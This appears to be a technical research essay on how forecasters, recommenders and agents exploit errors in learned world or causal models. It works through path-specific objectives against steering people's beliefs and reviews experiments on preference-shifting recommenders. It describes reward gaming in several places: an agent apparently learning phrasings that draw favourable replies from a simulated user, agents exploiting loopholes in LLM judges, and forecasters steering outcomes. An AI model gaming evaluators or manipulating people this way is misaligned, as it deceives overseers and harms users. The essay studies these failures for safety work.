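*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) distinguishes how much error a model has from which variables the error affects. In its grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and half of the twelve state variables are irrelevant to the task. The researchers added noise to either the relevant or the irrelevant variables of a perfect model. Two models whose total error differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant variables.

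Outside a grid world, that measure is hard to use because nobody can list the relevant variables in advance. An attempt to estimate their importance from a learned model failed. Which variables matter also depends on the task. Noise on a colour variable did no harm in the original task, but in a second task that variable determined which goal was correct. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models with the same total error can reverse from one task to another.

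Large learned models show a broadly similar pattern. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, kept training a world model for a block-pushing task. The first extra pass through the data cut its one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error fell by another 11%, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 checkpoints after the first pass, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Their test could not detect changes smaller than about four to seven percentage points, so it may have missed a small benefit. Before the extra training, success was 80% when the block started in a sparsely recorded part of the workspace and 100% when it started in the best-covered part.

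In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error was the worst of three at reaching distant goals. Prediction may not have been the cause. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) re-examines the same system, which reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It attributes the gap to the planner's objective and concludes that closing it required no change to the model. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of a reversal. The researchers took a recorded action and its result, then searched for another action that the model rated as a better way to reach that result. They found nearby actions with a lower predicted error that left the real system further from the goal.

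*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss is limited by the largest difference between the predicted and true cost of any plan it considers. Keeping this difference small is less demanding than keeping δ small, because errors about plans outside the search do no harm. But widening the search adds plans, which can increase the largest error and never reduces it.

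Researchers have tried many ways to make models accurate where it matters. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers. Some methods reweight the training data towards what the policy will encounter, some require the model to be right only about returns, and others train the model and policy towards a shared objective. Wei and colleagues also point out that in complex environments a model's error may not reach zero even with infinite data, because no setting of its parameters matches reality.

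### Choosing a predictor through a fitted model

The same limitation applies to predictors that influence their outcomes. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) studies a predictor chosen using a model of how people react to it. The protocol has three steps.

1. Deploy a varied set of predictors, chosen at random, and record what happens under each.
2. Fit a model of how the outcomes depend on the predictor, chosen from a family with a limited number of parameters.
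3. Pick the predictor with the lowest expected loss in the fitted model. This step requires computation but no new data.

Write L(θ) for the true expected loss of predictor θ and L̂(θ) for its loss in the fitted model. Let θ̂ be the predictor that step 3 picks and θ* the one that is really best. The excess risk, which is the price of relying on the model, splits into three parts:

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) = [L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L̂(θ̂) − L̂(θ*)] + [L̂(θ*) − L(θ*)].

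The middle bracket is never positive, because θ̂ has the lowest loss in the model. The left bracket is the counterpart of the exploitation gap, and the right one is the amount by which the model overstates the loss of the best predictor. Neither can exceed the model's largest error over all predictors. Lin and Zrnic divide that error into misspecification, which is the error of the best-fitting model in the family, and statistical error, which comes from fitting it to limited data. Hence

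excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

Lobel and Parr derive the matching result for policies. The loss from optimizing in the wrong model is at most twice the model's largest error in evaluating any policy.

In many settings the statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, but the misspecification error doesn't shrink at all. Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the published forecast θ, between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, and estimates β from forecasts spread evenly over the range. With enough flips the estimate settles at 0.25, and more flips only reduce the uncertainty around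 that value.

The fitted model then recommends publishing 0.75. At that value the line happens to cross the true curve, so the model correctly predicts a 68.75% chance of heads and a loss of 0.219. Publishing 1 would produce heads 80% of the time, for a loss of 0.2, but the model predicts a 75% chance and a loss of 0.25. The forecaster's loss is therefore 0.019 higher than necessary, even though the model was exactly right about the forecast it recommended. The bound allows an excess of up to 0.1.

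A missing cause has a similar effect. Lin and Zrnic show that if the predictor influences outcomes through several of its parameters and the model leaves one out, the remaining error can be as large as that parameter's effect, regardless of the amount of data. In their simulations with misspecified models, the excess risk fell quickly and then levelled off above zero.

A confidence interval does not reveal this. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) extends the protocol to several competing predictors and derives the statistical uncertainty of the result. That uncertainty is about the optimum of the best-fitting model, so in the coin example the interval would narrow around 0.75 and exclude the true optimum of 1.

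Lin and Zrnic nevertheless recommend using models, because the alternatives need much more data to improve. For a predictor with five parameters, halving the upper bound on one model-free method's excess risk takes about 64 times as much data, while halving the statistical error of a fitted model takes four times as much. A flexible model such as a neural network can also reduce misspecification if there is enough data to fit it.

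Lin and Zrnic's loss is based on realized outcomes, so it rewards steering. The best forecast for the coin is falsely certain and raises the chance of heads. But the derivation needs only a true loss and a fitted loss for every candidate, so the factor of two also applies to a counterfactual loss. The evidence for the fitted loss differs, because Lin and Zrnic can observe the outcome of every predictor they deploy, whereas the outcome behind a counterfactual loss may never occur.

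### Encoding a one-shot forecast

The exploitability theorem covers decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. A single forecast scored against its outcome doesn't directly fit this form. If we treat the published figure as the action and its expected score as the immediate reward, the outcome probabilities become part of the reward. All transition models are then equivalent, so the theorem implies nothing about exploitation. A discount of γ = 0 has the same effect, because rewards after the first step have zero weight.

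To bring the newspaper's forecast under the theorem, we have to make the outcome a state:

- In the starting state, the predictor picks one of finitely many forecasts, such as the 101 whole percentages.
- The next state records both the forecast and whether the bank suffered a run, which makes 202 possible states. The transition model supplies the probability of a run.
- That state pays the score of the recorded forecast against the recorded outcome, and the process then moves to an end state that pays nothing. The discount must be above zero.
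- Both outcomes must be possible after every forecast, in reality and in the learned model, so that every state is reachable.
- The predictor must be free to choose its forecast at random, with any probabilities. The 101 fixed forecasts alone form a finite set, which the theorem does not cover.

For a counterfactual loss, the "real" transition model must describe the world without the forbidden influence, rather than the world in which depositors read the forecast.

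In this setting the theorem reduces to simple algebra. A randomizing predictor's expected score is a weighted average of the scores of the individual forecasts. The model's scores rank all such averages correctly only if they equal the true scores multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any other error in the model reverses the ranking of at least one pair of averages.

In the newspaper example, the model puts the probability of a run without an announcement at 20% when it is really 30%. Under the quadratic score (one minus the loss), a forecast of 50% really earns 0.50 and a forecast of 0% earns 0.40, but the model gives them 0.50 and 0.60. It therefore ranks the 0% forecast ahead by 0.10 when it is really behind by 0.10. The optimized predictor publishes 20%, which has a true counterfactual loss of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the best forecast, 30%. Only 0.02 of the 0.12 exploitation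 gap therefore comes from choosing the wrong forecast. The other 0.10 arises because the run is more predictable in the model than in reality.

Errors also cannot compound here, because only one transition is uncertain. The model's probability of a run is off by ten percentage points, and the quadratic score ranges from −1 to 1, so the model's estimate of any forecast's expected score is off by at most 0.2. A simulation of depositors' behavior over several weeks has many uncertain transitions, so the safe horizon matters again.

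## When does a predictor with a counterfactual loss exploit its model?

A forecaster that announces one number, and whose score ignores everyone's reaction to it, has little to gain from errors in its causal model. It has more to gain when the designer permits some of the forecast's influence, or when the output is a text. The comparison with model-based reinforcement learning pairs up the parts like this:

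| Model-based reinforcement learning | Counterfactual scoring |
|---|---|
| Action or policy | Output, such as a published forecast |
| World model | Learned causal model |
| Return in the world model | Model-computed loss, with the sign reversed |
| Return in the real environment | True counterfactual loss, with the sign reversed |
| Collecting new data by acting | Often no equivalent, because the scored world never occurs |

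*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) makes the same substitution in another setting. A language model predicts the result of running an AI agent's solution, and the agent trains on a score taken from that prediction. The training algorithm is unchanged, but it now raises the estimated score instead of the real one.

As with policies, an error in the model can mislead the optimizer only if its size varies with the output.

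### A single number with every path cut

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p, the score ignores all of the forecast's influence, and training cannot change the causal model. The model gives the event a probability m in the world without an announcement, and the real probability there is μ. Under squared loss, the model-computed loss is

(p − m)² + m(1 − m).

The second term doesn't depend on p, so the best answer is p = m. If the forecast is a quantity such as a price, the best answer is likewise the model's mean.

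The true counterfactual loss of that answer is (m − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The model's error therefore adds (m − μ)² to the lowest possible loss, or 0.01 for an error of ten percentage points. The forecast is off by the same amount as the model. The simulated event has the same probability whatever the forecaster announces, so the forecaster gains nothing by announcing a more alarming number.

The exploitation gap here is (μ − m)(1 − 2m), which reflects ordinary inaccuracy in the model and can have either sign. If the real probability μ is 0.6, a model that gives m = 0.7 understates the loss of the chosen forecast by 0.04, and a model that gives m = 0.55 overstates it by 0.005.

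### An announcement whose effect the model misroutes

Suppose a public agency announces the probability p that a town's petrol stations will run dry next week. If nobody reacts, the probability is 0.6. Drivers who hear the forecast fill their tanks early, which adds 0.3p to that probability. The designer treats the drivers' beliefs as delicate but allows the forecast to influence fuel companies' deliveries, though the companies don't in fact react to it. Without the drivers' reaction, the probability is 0.6 whatever the agency announces, so forecasting 0.6 gives the lowest true counterfactual loss.

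The learned causal model has the right total effect but wrongly attributes s of the 0.3 to the fuel companies. This is misrouting, the wrong attribution of influence from a forbidden path to a permitted one. When the scoring procedure cuts the drivers' reaction, the misrouted part stays in, and the model computes a shortage probability of

q = 0.6 + sp.

The loss is (1 − p)² if the stations run dry and p² if they don't, so the model-computed loss is

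q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² + q(1 − 2p) = (1 − 2s)p² + (s − 1.2)p + 0.6.

For s below 0.5, this is lowest at

p = (1.2 − s) / (2 − 4s),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Setting s = 0 in the loss gives the true counterfactual loss, (p − 0.6)² + 0.24. The last column below is the expected loss on real outcomes, when drivers do hear the forecast.

| Misrouted effect s | Announced p | Model-computed loss | True counterfactual loss | Exploitation gap | Loss on real outcomes |
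|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.026 | 0.170 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.183 | 0.294 | 0.111 | 0.128 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

With s = 0.2, the forecast is 0.23 too high, although the model's probability is never more than 0.2 too high. Most of this error arises because the predictor tries to be accurate in the wrong model. A forecast p that matches the probability it produces in that model must satisfy p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.75. The remaining 0.08 comes from steering, because a higher announcement makes the shortage more certain in the model, and a more certain event is easier to predict.

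The gap between the two losses at forecast p is sp(2p − 1). With s = 0.3, it is 0.036 at the correct forecast of 0.6 and 0.300 at the forecast the optimizer chooses. The same modelling error therefore affects the score more than eight times as much at the chosen forecast. The optimizer moves to where the model understates the loss most because, in this range of forecasts, the lowest model-computed loss lies in the same direction.

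When the model misroutes the whole effect, the model-computed loss equals the expected loss on real outcomes. The agency then announces that a shortage is certain, as it would if nobody had tried to remove the reward for steering. The loss on real outcomes also falls as the misrouting gets worse, so an auditor who compared forecasts with events would give the highest rating to the model with the most misrouting.

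The algebra is the same as for the coin studied by Lin and Zrnic, apart from the starting probability of 0.5.

Misrouting does much less damage when a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose drivers respond to a warning by driving less, which subtracts 0.3p from the probability of a shortage, and the model attributes all of this effect to the fuel companies. The agency announces 0.47, and the exploitation gap is only 0.009. The gap is small because a higher announcement makes the shortage less likely in the model, so a forecast near 100% scores badly.

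### Whether an inaccurate model still removes the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their estimates of how the delicate variable would behave by default may be inaccurate, but say that all of these estimates remove the incentive to control it, because the scoring model contains no chain of arrows from the output to the delicate variable. This is correct for the graph that produces the score. In the petrol example, nothing in that graph connects the announcement to the drivers' beliefs, whatever the value of s.

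In the world, however, the announcement can make a shortage more likely only by alarming drivers, which is the forbidden route. The agency announces 1.00 because it scores better in its model when a shortage is more certain. It therefore behaves as it would if it had the full incentive to alarm drivers, although formally it has no such incentive.

The claim protects against errors in the baseline. If the model is wrong about what drivers would do without an announcement, and starts from 0.55 instead of 0.6, the agency announces 0.55 and gains nothing by alarming anyone. But the claim does not protect against errors about which route the influence takes. Farquhar and colleagues say that defining the causal graph and its variables is one of the difficulties of using their method in real settings.

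Observed behaviour may not reveal which causal graph is correct. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an example in which a decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. An alternative graph has no arrow from W to the utility and sets the utility to 2D. Both graphs produce the same data under every policy, but only the original contains an incentive to control W.

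Suppose W is delicate and the default decision is 0. With W held at its default of 0, choosing D = 1 is actually worth 1. In the alternative diagram, the same choice is worth 2, because that diagram sends all of W's influence along a path that bypasses W. An experimenter could tell the diagrams apart by setting W independently of D, but that is hard if W is what the public believes.

Carey also points out that graphs show whether an incentive can be present, not how strong it is. Strength matters a lot in the petrol example, where misrouting a third of the effect raises the forecast by 0.09 and misrouting all of it raises the forecast by 0.40. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a broader and more conservative notion of an incentive to influence, partly because the usual definition treats some influence produced by optimization as merely an accidental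 side effect.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user, ten types of article and a population of small neural networks that act as recommenders. At each step, it draws a batch of users, with loyal types appearing more often. A recommender picks an article type for each user and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks.

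Clicks make that type of user more loyal, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. By default, this process favours recommenders whose users have developed predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the recommender may influence.

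They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy, computing it with preferences held at a baseline. The fixed-state version used the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline used a simulation of how preferences would have developed under random recommendations. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift of preferences compared with the unmodified recommender. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

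An older remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users at every step, looked better at first because it slowed learning. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift because users' tastes shift faster when they see the same topic more often.

The two cruder baselines were wrong about how preferences would naturally develop, but they worked almost as well as the policy baseline. This supports the claim that errors in the baseline are fairly harmless. However, the simulator computed every counterfactual click from the true click probabilities, so the score contained no influence assigned to the wrong causal path. The experiment therefore does not test a learned model that gets the causal paths wrong.

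### Recommenders trained in a learned user model

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did learn the user model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose preferences shift in response to what they see, and recorded 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each. They trained a transformer on 7,500 of these histories to predict users' next preferences from their past recommendations and choices. They then trained recommenders inside the learned model and tested them on the original simulated users, whose true preferences were known.

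One recommender maximized engagement alone. Another maximized the sum of three terms: engagement under users' current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two terms score the recommendations against preferences the recommender did not shape, much as a path-specific objective does. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) list this work both under path-specific objectives and under impact measures, which penalize change itself.

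The researchers also trained both kinds of recommender directly on the true user dynamics. The table shows each recommender's result on its training objective.

| Objective | Trained on | Learned model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | True dynamics | 5.58 | 7.49 |
| Engagement alone | Learned model | 6.49 | 6.40 |
| Sum of three terms | True dynamics | 14.87 | 16.05 |
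| Sum of three terms | Learned model | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The learned model's estimates for the recommenders trained inside it were close to the truth, and slightly too low for the three-term objective, so there was little exploitation as measured by the exploitation gap. But for both objectives, the recommender trained in the learned model scored higher in that model than the one trained on the true dynamics, and lower under the true dynamics. These are ranking reversals as defined in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Compared with training on the true dynamics, training in the learned model lowered engagement by 1.09 points and the sum by 0.53 points.

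Carroll and colleagues emphasize the more encouraging result that, on the three-term measure, the learned model correctly scored the recommender trained with the extra terms far above the one trained on engagement alone. But the model greatly overestimated the latter's score, at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36. Nearly all of that error came from the two counterfactual terms. For engagement under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, the model's estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. That recommender was not trained on the counterfactual terms, so its training had not selected for this error. But the result suggests that a model can predict current behaviour well and still be badly wrong about a world without the recommender.

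The setting was favourable in several ways. The recommenders chose among only six distributions of content, so there was little to search. The researchers also assumed they knew how users choose between items given their preferences. When they deliberately made that assumption somewhat wrong, the model still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics. With real people, nobody could check the predicted preferences directly, because only choices are observable.

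### Text and other rich outputs

A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, while a 200-word report using a 20,000-word vocabulary has about 10⁸⁶⁰, most of them gibberish. The model makes the same errors on many of these reports, but an optimizer that picks the best-scoring one still has far more chances to find a report that the model overrates.

The errors the search can exploit depend on which causal paths from the report to the event the score includes. If it includes none, the simulated event is the same whatever the report contains, and the search can exploit only errors in the component that grades the report against the event, which is often another language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent can satisfy a language-model judge through loopholes in the judge's instructions without solving the task. If the score includes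 some of these paths, the causal model must also simulate how people respond to each wording, and the search can also exploit errors in those simulated responses.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) contains a direct test with simulated people. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to handle customer-service tasks in conversation with a user simulated by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The reward depended on whether the company's database ended in the correct state, so only the user was simulated. They trained one agent with a user whose replies were nearly deterministic (sampling temperature 0.1) and another with a user whose replies varied more (temperature 1.0).

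The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards, and sooner. When the researchers replaced the user with a different model, GPT-4.1, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with the original simulated user did not decline. The agent trained with the more varied user kept a stable or rising score with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the agent trained with the predictable user.

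The researchers think the first agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so the decline shows that the agent had overfitted to one simulator, but not how it would have done with people.

Other flaws in simulated users could have a similar effect. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that tends to agree with the agent's mistakes, so the agent can seek agreement instead of completing the task. A forecaster whose simulated readers are too easily persuaded would similarly have a reason to write persuasively. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes the drift that follows when an agent explores situations its simulator never saw in training. The survey reports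 more stable results from simulators with a restricted range of outputs.

Training on simulated responses can still work well. The same survey cites an experiment on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, in which agents trained in a simulated environment outperformed agents trained in the real one. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on rewards from a learned model of user engagement performed about as well as much larger models, including OpenAI's o3.

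The predicted rewards in that experiment had a correlation of 0.70 with users' ratings, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those ratings. The predictions were accurate enough to improve the model, but the correlation doesn't measure how accurate they would be for outputs selected by a much longer search.

### Errors that real outcomes cannot correct

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that exploits its model tends to expose the model's error. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) studied this in 31 simulated tasks. An active agent trained a policy in its world model, acted in the real environment and added the results to its data. A passive agent trained on everything the active agent had collected but never acted itself. A third agent received the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only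 in its random starting parameters.

Both agents that could not act tended to do worse than the active agent, and their world models made larger errors in the situations they reached when tested. In a simple maze, only the active agent found the goal. Chen and colleagues explain that an active agent records what happens in situations where its model wrongly predicts a high reward, while another agent's data may not cover those situations. Gathering new experience equal to 6% of its dataset was enough for an offline agent to match the active agent's performance.

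For the petrol forecast, acting produces new data about the wrong question. The agency publishes p, drivers hear it, and the stations run dry with probability

0.6 + 0.3p = 0.6 + sp + (0.3 − s)p.

The misrouted share s cancels out. With s = 0.2, the agency announces 0.83, and its model correctly predicts that shortages will actually follow 85% of the time. Thousands more announcements would confirm this prediction without changing s. The score depends on how often shortages would occur if fuel companies had heard the forecast and drivers had not, and no announcement to the whole town produces that situation.

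A better-specified model doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues show that misspecification error disappears when the model family contains the true model. The family here contains the true model (s = 0), but it also contains wrong models that fit the records of announcements and shortages equally well.

Even the total effect of 0.3 can be hard to learn from past forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that records of a deterministic predictor are not generally enough to identify its effect. If the agency always issues the same forecast under the same conditions, the records don't show how much of the outcome is due to the forecast and how much to the conditions. Some randomness in the forecasts solves this problem. Forecasts that take only a few discrete values can also solve it, as can a predictor much more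 complex than the relationships it influences. All three solutions require records of the forecasts as well as the outcomes. Those records could establish the total effect of 0.3, but not how much of it comes through each path.

Measuring the steps along each path helps to divide the effect among the paths. If deliveries never change after an announcement, the effect cannot have passed through deliveries, and the agency can correct s. But some path-specific quantities cannot be determined even when researchers can experiment on every variable.

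In half of 100 hypothetical towns, drivers would panic-buy without any announcement. Once the agency publishes a forecast, half of the towns run out of petrol only if drivers panic. The other half run out only if drivers stay calm, perhaps because panic there prompts emergency deliveries. An experimenter who publishes the forecast and controls whether drivers panic will find shortages in half of the towns either way.

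The path-specific question is how many towns would run out if the agency published the forecast and drivers behaved as they would have without it. The answer is all 100 if the towns that would panic even without the forecast are the ones where panic causes shortages, none if they are the ones where panic prevents shortages, and 50 if the two traits are unrelated. The experimental results are the same in all three cases.

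Researchers usually handle this by assuming that the traits are unrelated, which they call cross-world independence. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows how this assumption lets them combine separate experiments into an answer. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains that no experiment can enforce or refute the assumption, because seeing both traits would require conflicting interventions on the same case. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions behind such estimates.

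*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example where the assumption fails, and reviews methods that avoid relying on it by reporting a range of possible values. In the example of the 100 towns, that range runs from none of the towns to all of them.

The equations of a learned causal model still imply a single answer, but Carey doubts that even a capable AI system would have learned the right one. Doing well under a wide range of interventions may require knowing what each intervention causes, but it does not require correct answers about situations that cannot happen.

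## Can joint training push the model to misroute influence?

In the petrol example, the misrouted effect s was a fixed mistake in the causal model, which the agency's forecaster could exploit but not change. Joint training adjusts both the outputs and the causal model that evaluates them to lower a single loss, so it can also change s, even if nobody intends it. If the forecaster and the causal model are parts of one neural network, an ordinary training step changes every parameter that affects the loss, including those that divide the announcement's effect between fuel companies and drivers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation between two fixed transition models, whereas here training changes the learned model in whichever direction lowers the loss that model computes.

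### How the loss changes with the misrouted effect

The model-computed loss of an announcement p is p² + q(1 − 2p), where q = 0.6 + sp is the shortage probability used for scoring. Its rate of change with s is

∂L/∂s = p(1 − 2p).

At the correct forecast of 0.6, this slope is −0.12, so a training step that lowers the loss raises s. The slope is the same at s = 0, where the causal model is correct, so joint training can create misrouting in a model that had none.

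Records of announcements and shortages provide no counterweight, because they fit every value of s equally well.

The process also speeds up, because the best announcement rises with s and the slope steepens from −0.12 at p = 0.6 to −0.56 at p = 0.83 and −1 at p = 1. If the agency always publishes the best forecast for the current s, and each training step raises s by a tenth of the slope's size, then s is still just below 0.1 after six steps but has passed 0.3, the drivers' entire effect, after eleven.

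The records determine only the total effect of 0.3, so s can exceed 0.3 if the model gives the drivers a negative effect to compensate. Suppose s = 0.4. In this model, an announcement of 100% makes a shortage certain through the fuel companies alone, and the drivers' reaction lowers the probability by 0.1. This implausible model still predicts the right number of actual shortages. Its model-computed loss is 0, while the true counterfactual loss is 0.4.

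### Forecasts below 50%

The slope changes sign at p = 0.5. Suppose the probability of a shortage without any reaction is 0.3 instead of 0.6. At the correct forecast of 0.3, the slope is +0.12, so training lowers s. If fitting had wrongly left s at 0.2, joint training would reduce the error.

The improvement is accidental. If the loss rises with s, training keeps lowering s past 0 unless the designer has ruled out negative values. When s is negative, the model includes a calming effect from the fuel companies that doesn't exist and overstates the drivers' panic to match the records. In both examples, the loss falls when the permitted influence moves the outcome's probability further from 50%, because a more certain event is easier to predict. This can make the causal model better or worse, depending on the facts.

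### How much data on the permitted path is enough

The agency can measure the permitted path directly, for example by recording deliveries after each announcement. Suppose it has n such records and each carries information I about s, meaning that one record alone would determine s with a standard error of 1/√I. If the true value is 0 and the counterfactual loss has weight λ in training, the total to minimize is approximately

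λL(p, s) + (nI/2)s².

Near p = 0.6, the two terms balance at

s ≈ 0.12λ/(nI).

With λ = 1, I = 4 and 100 records, s is 0.0003, which is too small to notice. But many training procedures average both terms over the same examples, which amounts to setting λ = n. Then s is 0.03 however much data the agency collects, and it rises to about 0.042 once the forecast adjusts to the new s. With half as much information per record (I = 2), the pull grows faster than the penalty, so s rises until it reaches whatever limit the model imposes.

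Some shift occurs at any positive weight, because the penalty for misfitting the data is quadratic and therefore almost flat near the truth, while the slope of the counterfactual loss is already −0.12 there. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) derives a similar quadratic cost for networks that predict a person's outcome with and without a treatment. If the data show only one of the two outcomes for each person, misjudging the average effect by e raises the loss by as little as

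e² / (4(σ₀² + σ₁²)),

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the two outcomes. If both outcomes are known and the network predicts them jointly, the cost is e²/(2Var(δ)), where δ is the difference between a person's two outcomes. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the second cost is 20 times the first. So knowing both outcomes would hold a causal model in place much more firmly, but outside simulated data nobody observes both for the same person.

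### An untouched world that looks too predictable

If the designer cuts every path, the model has no influence left to misroute, but it still has to supply m, the probability of the event in the world without an announcement. Joint training can change m too. The loss is p² + m(1 − 2p), so its slope in m is 1 − 2p. At p = m = 0.6 the slope is −0.2, so training raises m to lower the loss. In general, training moves m away from 50% and towards 0 or 1.

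Observations of weeks without an announcement limit the shift. If the real probability is μ and the agency has n such observations, a small weight λ shifts m by about

λ(2μ − 1)μ(1 − μ)/n,

or 0.048λ/n for μ = 0.6. At λ = n the shift is larger than this approximation suggests, and m settles at about 0.68. The agency then announces 68% for an event with a real probability of 60%. Its model-computed loss is 0.218 and its true counterfactual loss 0.246. If the agency has never been silent, it may have no such observations, and training can bring the loss to zero with a model in which the untouched world is perfectly predictable.

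This gives a concrete mechanism for Rubi and Johannes's worry that training may favour an easily predicted counterfactual world over an accurate one.

The effect is milder for a forecast of a quantity such as a price. Under squared loss, the model-computed loss is (p − m)² plus the variance the model assigns to the price, where p is the forecast and m is the model's mean. Training can lower the loss by shrinking that variance, but once p = m, moving the mean doesn't lower it further. The forecast stays correct, and only the stated uncertainty is too small.

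### Jointly trained world models

Reinforcement learning researchers have trained a policy and a world model on one objective deliberately, in order to fix the objective mismatch between accurate models and useful ones. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derived such an objective and worked out what it does to the model. In stochastic environments, the jointly optimal model does not match reality. It gives a trajectory τ the probability

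q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′),

where p is the real probability, R is the (positive) return, and the sum runs over all trajectories. The model is therefore the true one reweighted by return.

Suppose a policy leads to two equally likely trajectories, with returns of 1 and 3. The real expected return is 2. The reweighted model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so its expected return is 2.5. Training the policy on that figure would reward it for the model's overestimate of how likely the better trajectory is.

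Eysenbach and colleagues correct for this with a penalty. They replace the reward r at each step with, up to a constant,

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q),

where p and q are the real and modelled probabilities of the transition that occurred. The second term is negative wherever the model overstates a transition's probability. They prove that the resulting objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return, whatever the model and policy. In the example with two trajectories, the corresponding calculation is

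¼(log 1 + log 2) + ¾(log 3 + log ⅔) = log 2,

which is exactly the logarithm of the real expected return. The model is still optimistic, but the objective no longer overstates the return.

An earlier method, VMBPO, shows how much depends on the form of the objective. *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced it, and it also updates the dynamics and the policy together with a log-ratio term. However, it leaves out the logarithm of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues show that its objective is then an upper bound on expected return and seeks risk. For a temperature η it is approximately

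E[R] + (η/2)Var(R).

With η = 1, the exact objective assigns a value of 1 to a policy that always earns 1. It assigns 1.26 to a policy that earns 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, even though that policy averages only 0.9. In an experiment with three states, VMBPO chose a state from which wind blew the agent away half the time, and this choice earned less than the alternative.

Wei and colleagues describe a method that produces the same return-weighted model for a different reason. The method uses the model only to generate trajectories and multiplies each return by p(τ)/q(τ). In the example, the weights are 2 and 2/3, so both weighted returns equal 2. The estimate of the expected return is correct and has no variance, even though the model that generated the trajectories is wrong.

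Both corrections require the ratio p/q, which nobody knows in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that distinguishes real transitions from modelled ones, and their guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. A classifier trained on the agency's announcements and shortages could not estimate the ratio needed to correct s, because every value of s produces the same records.

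### What happened on robot tasks

The optimism showed in the models' predictions. In a grid world where noise pushed the agent in random directions, the learned model predicted that the noise would push it towards the goal. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that the puck would drift towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. Another model predicted that a running robot would stay upright after it tripped.

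On the larger robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the log-ratio penalty from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration and lowered performance, but they kept the joint objective for the model. Combining an optimistic model with the original reward can overstate returns. Even so, the method matched MBPO, an established method that fits its model to data in the usual way, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, which suggests exploitation, while the jointly trained system's estimates stayed more accurate.

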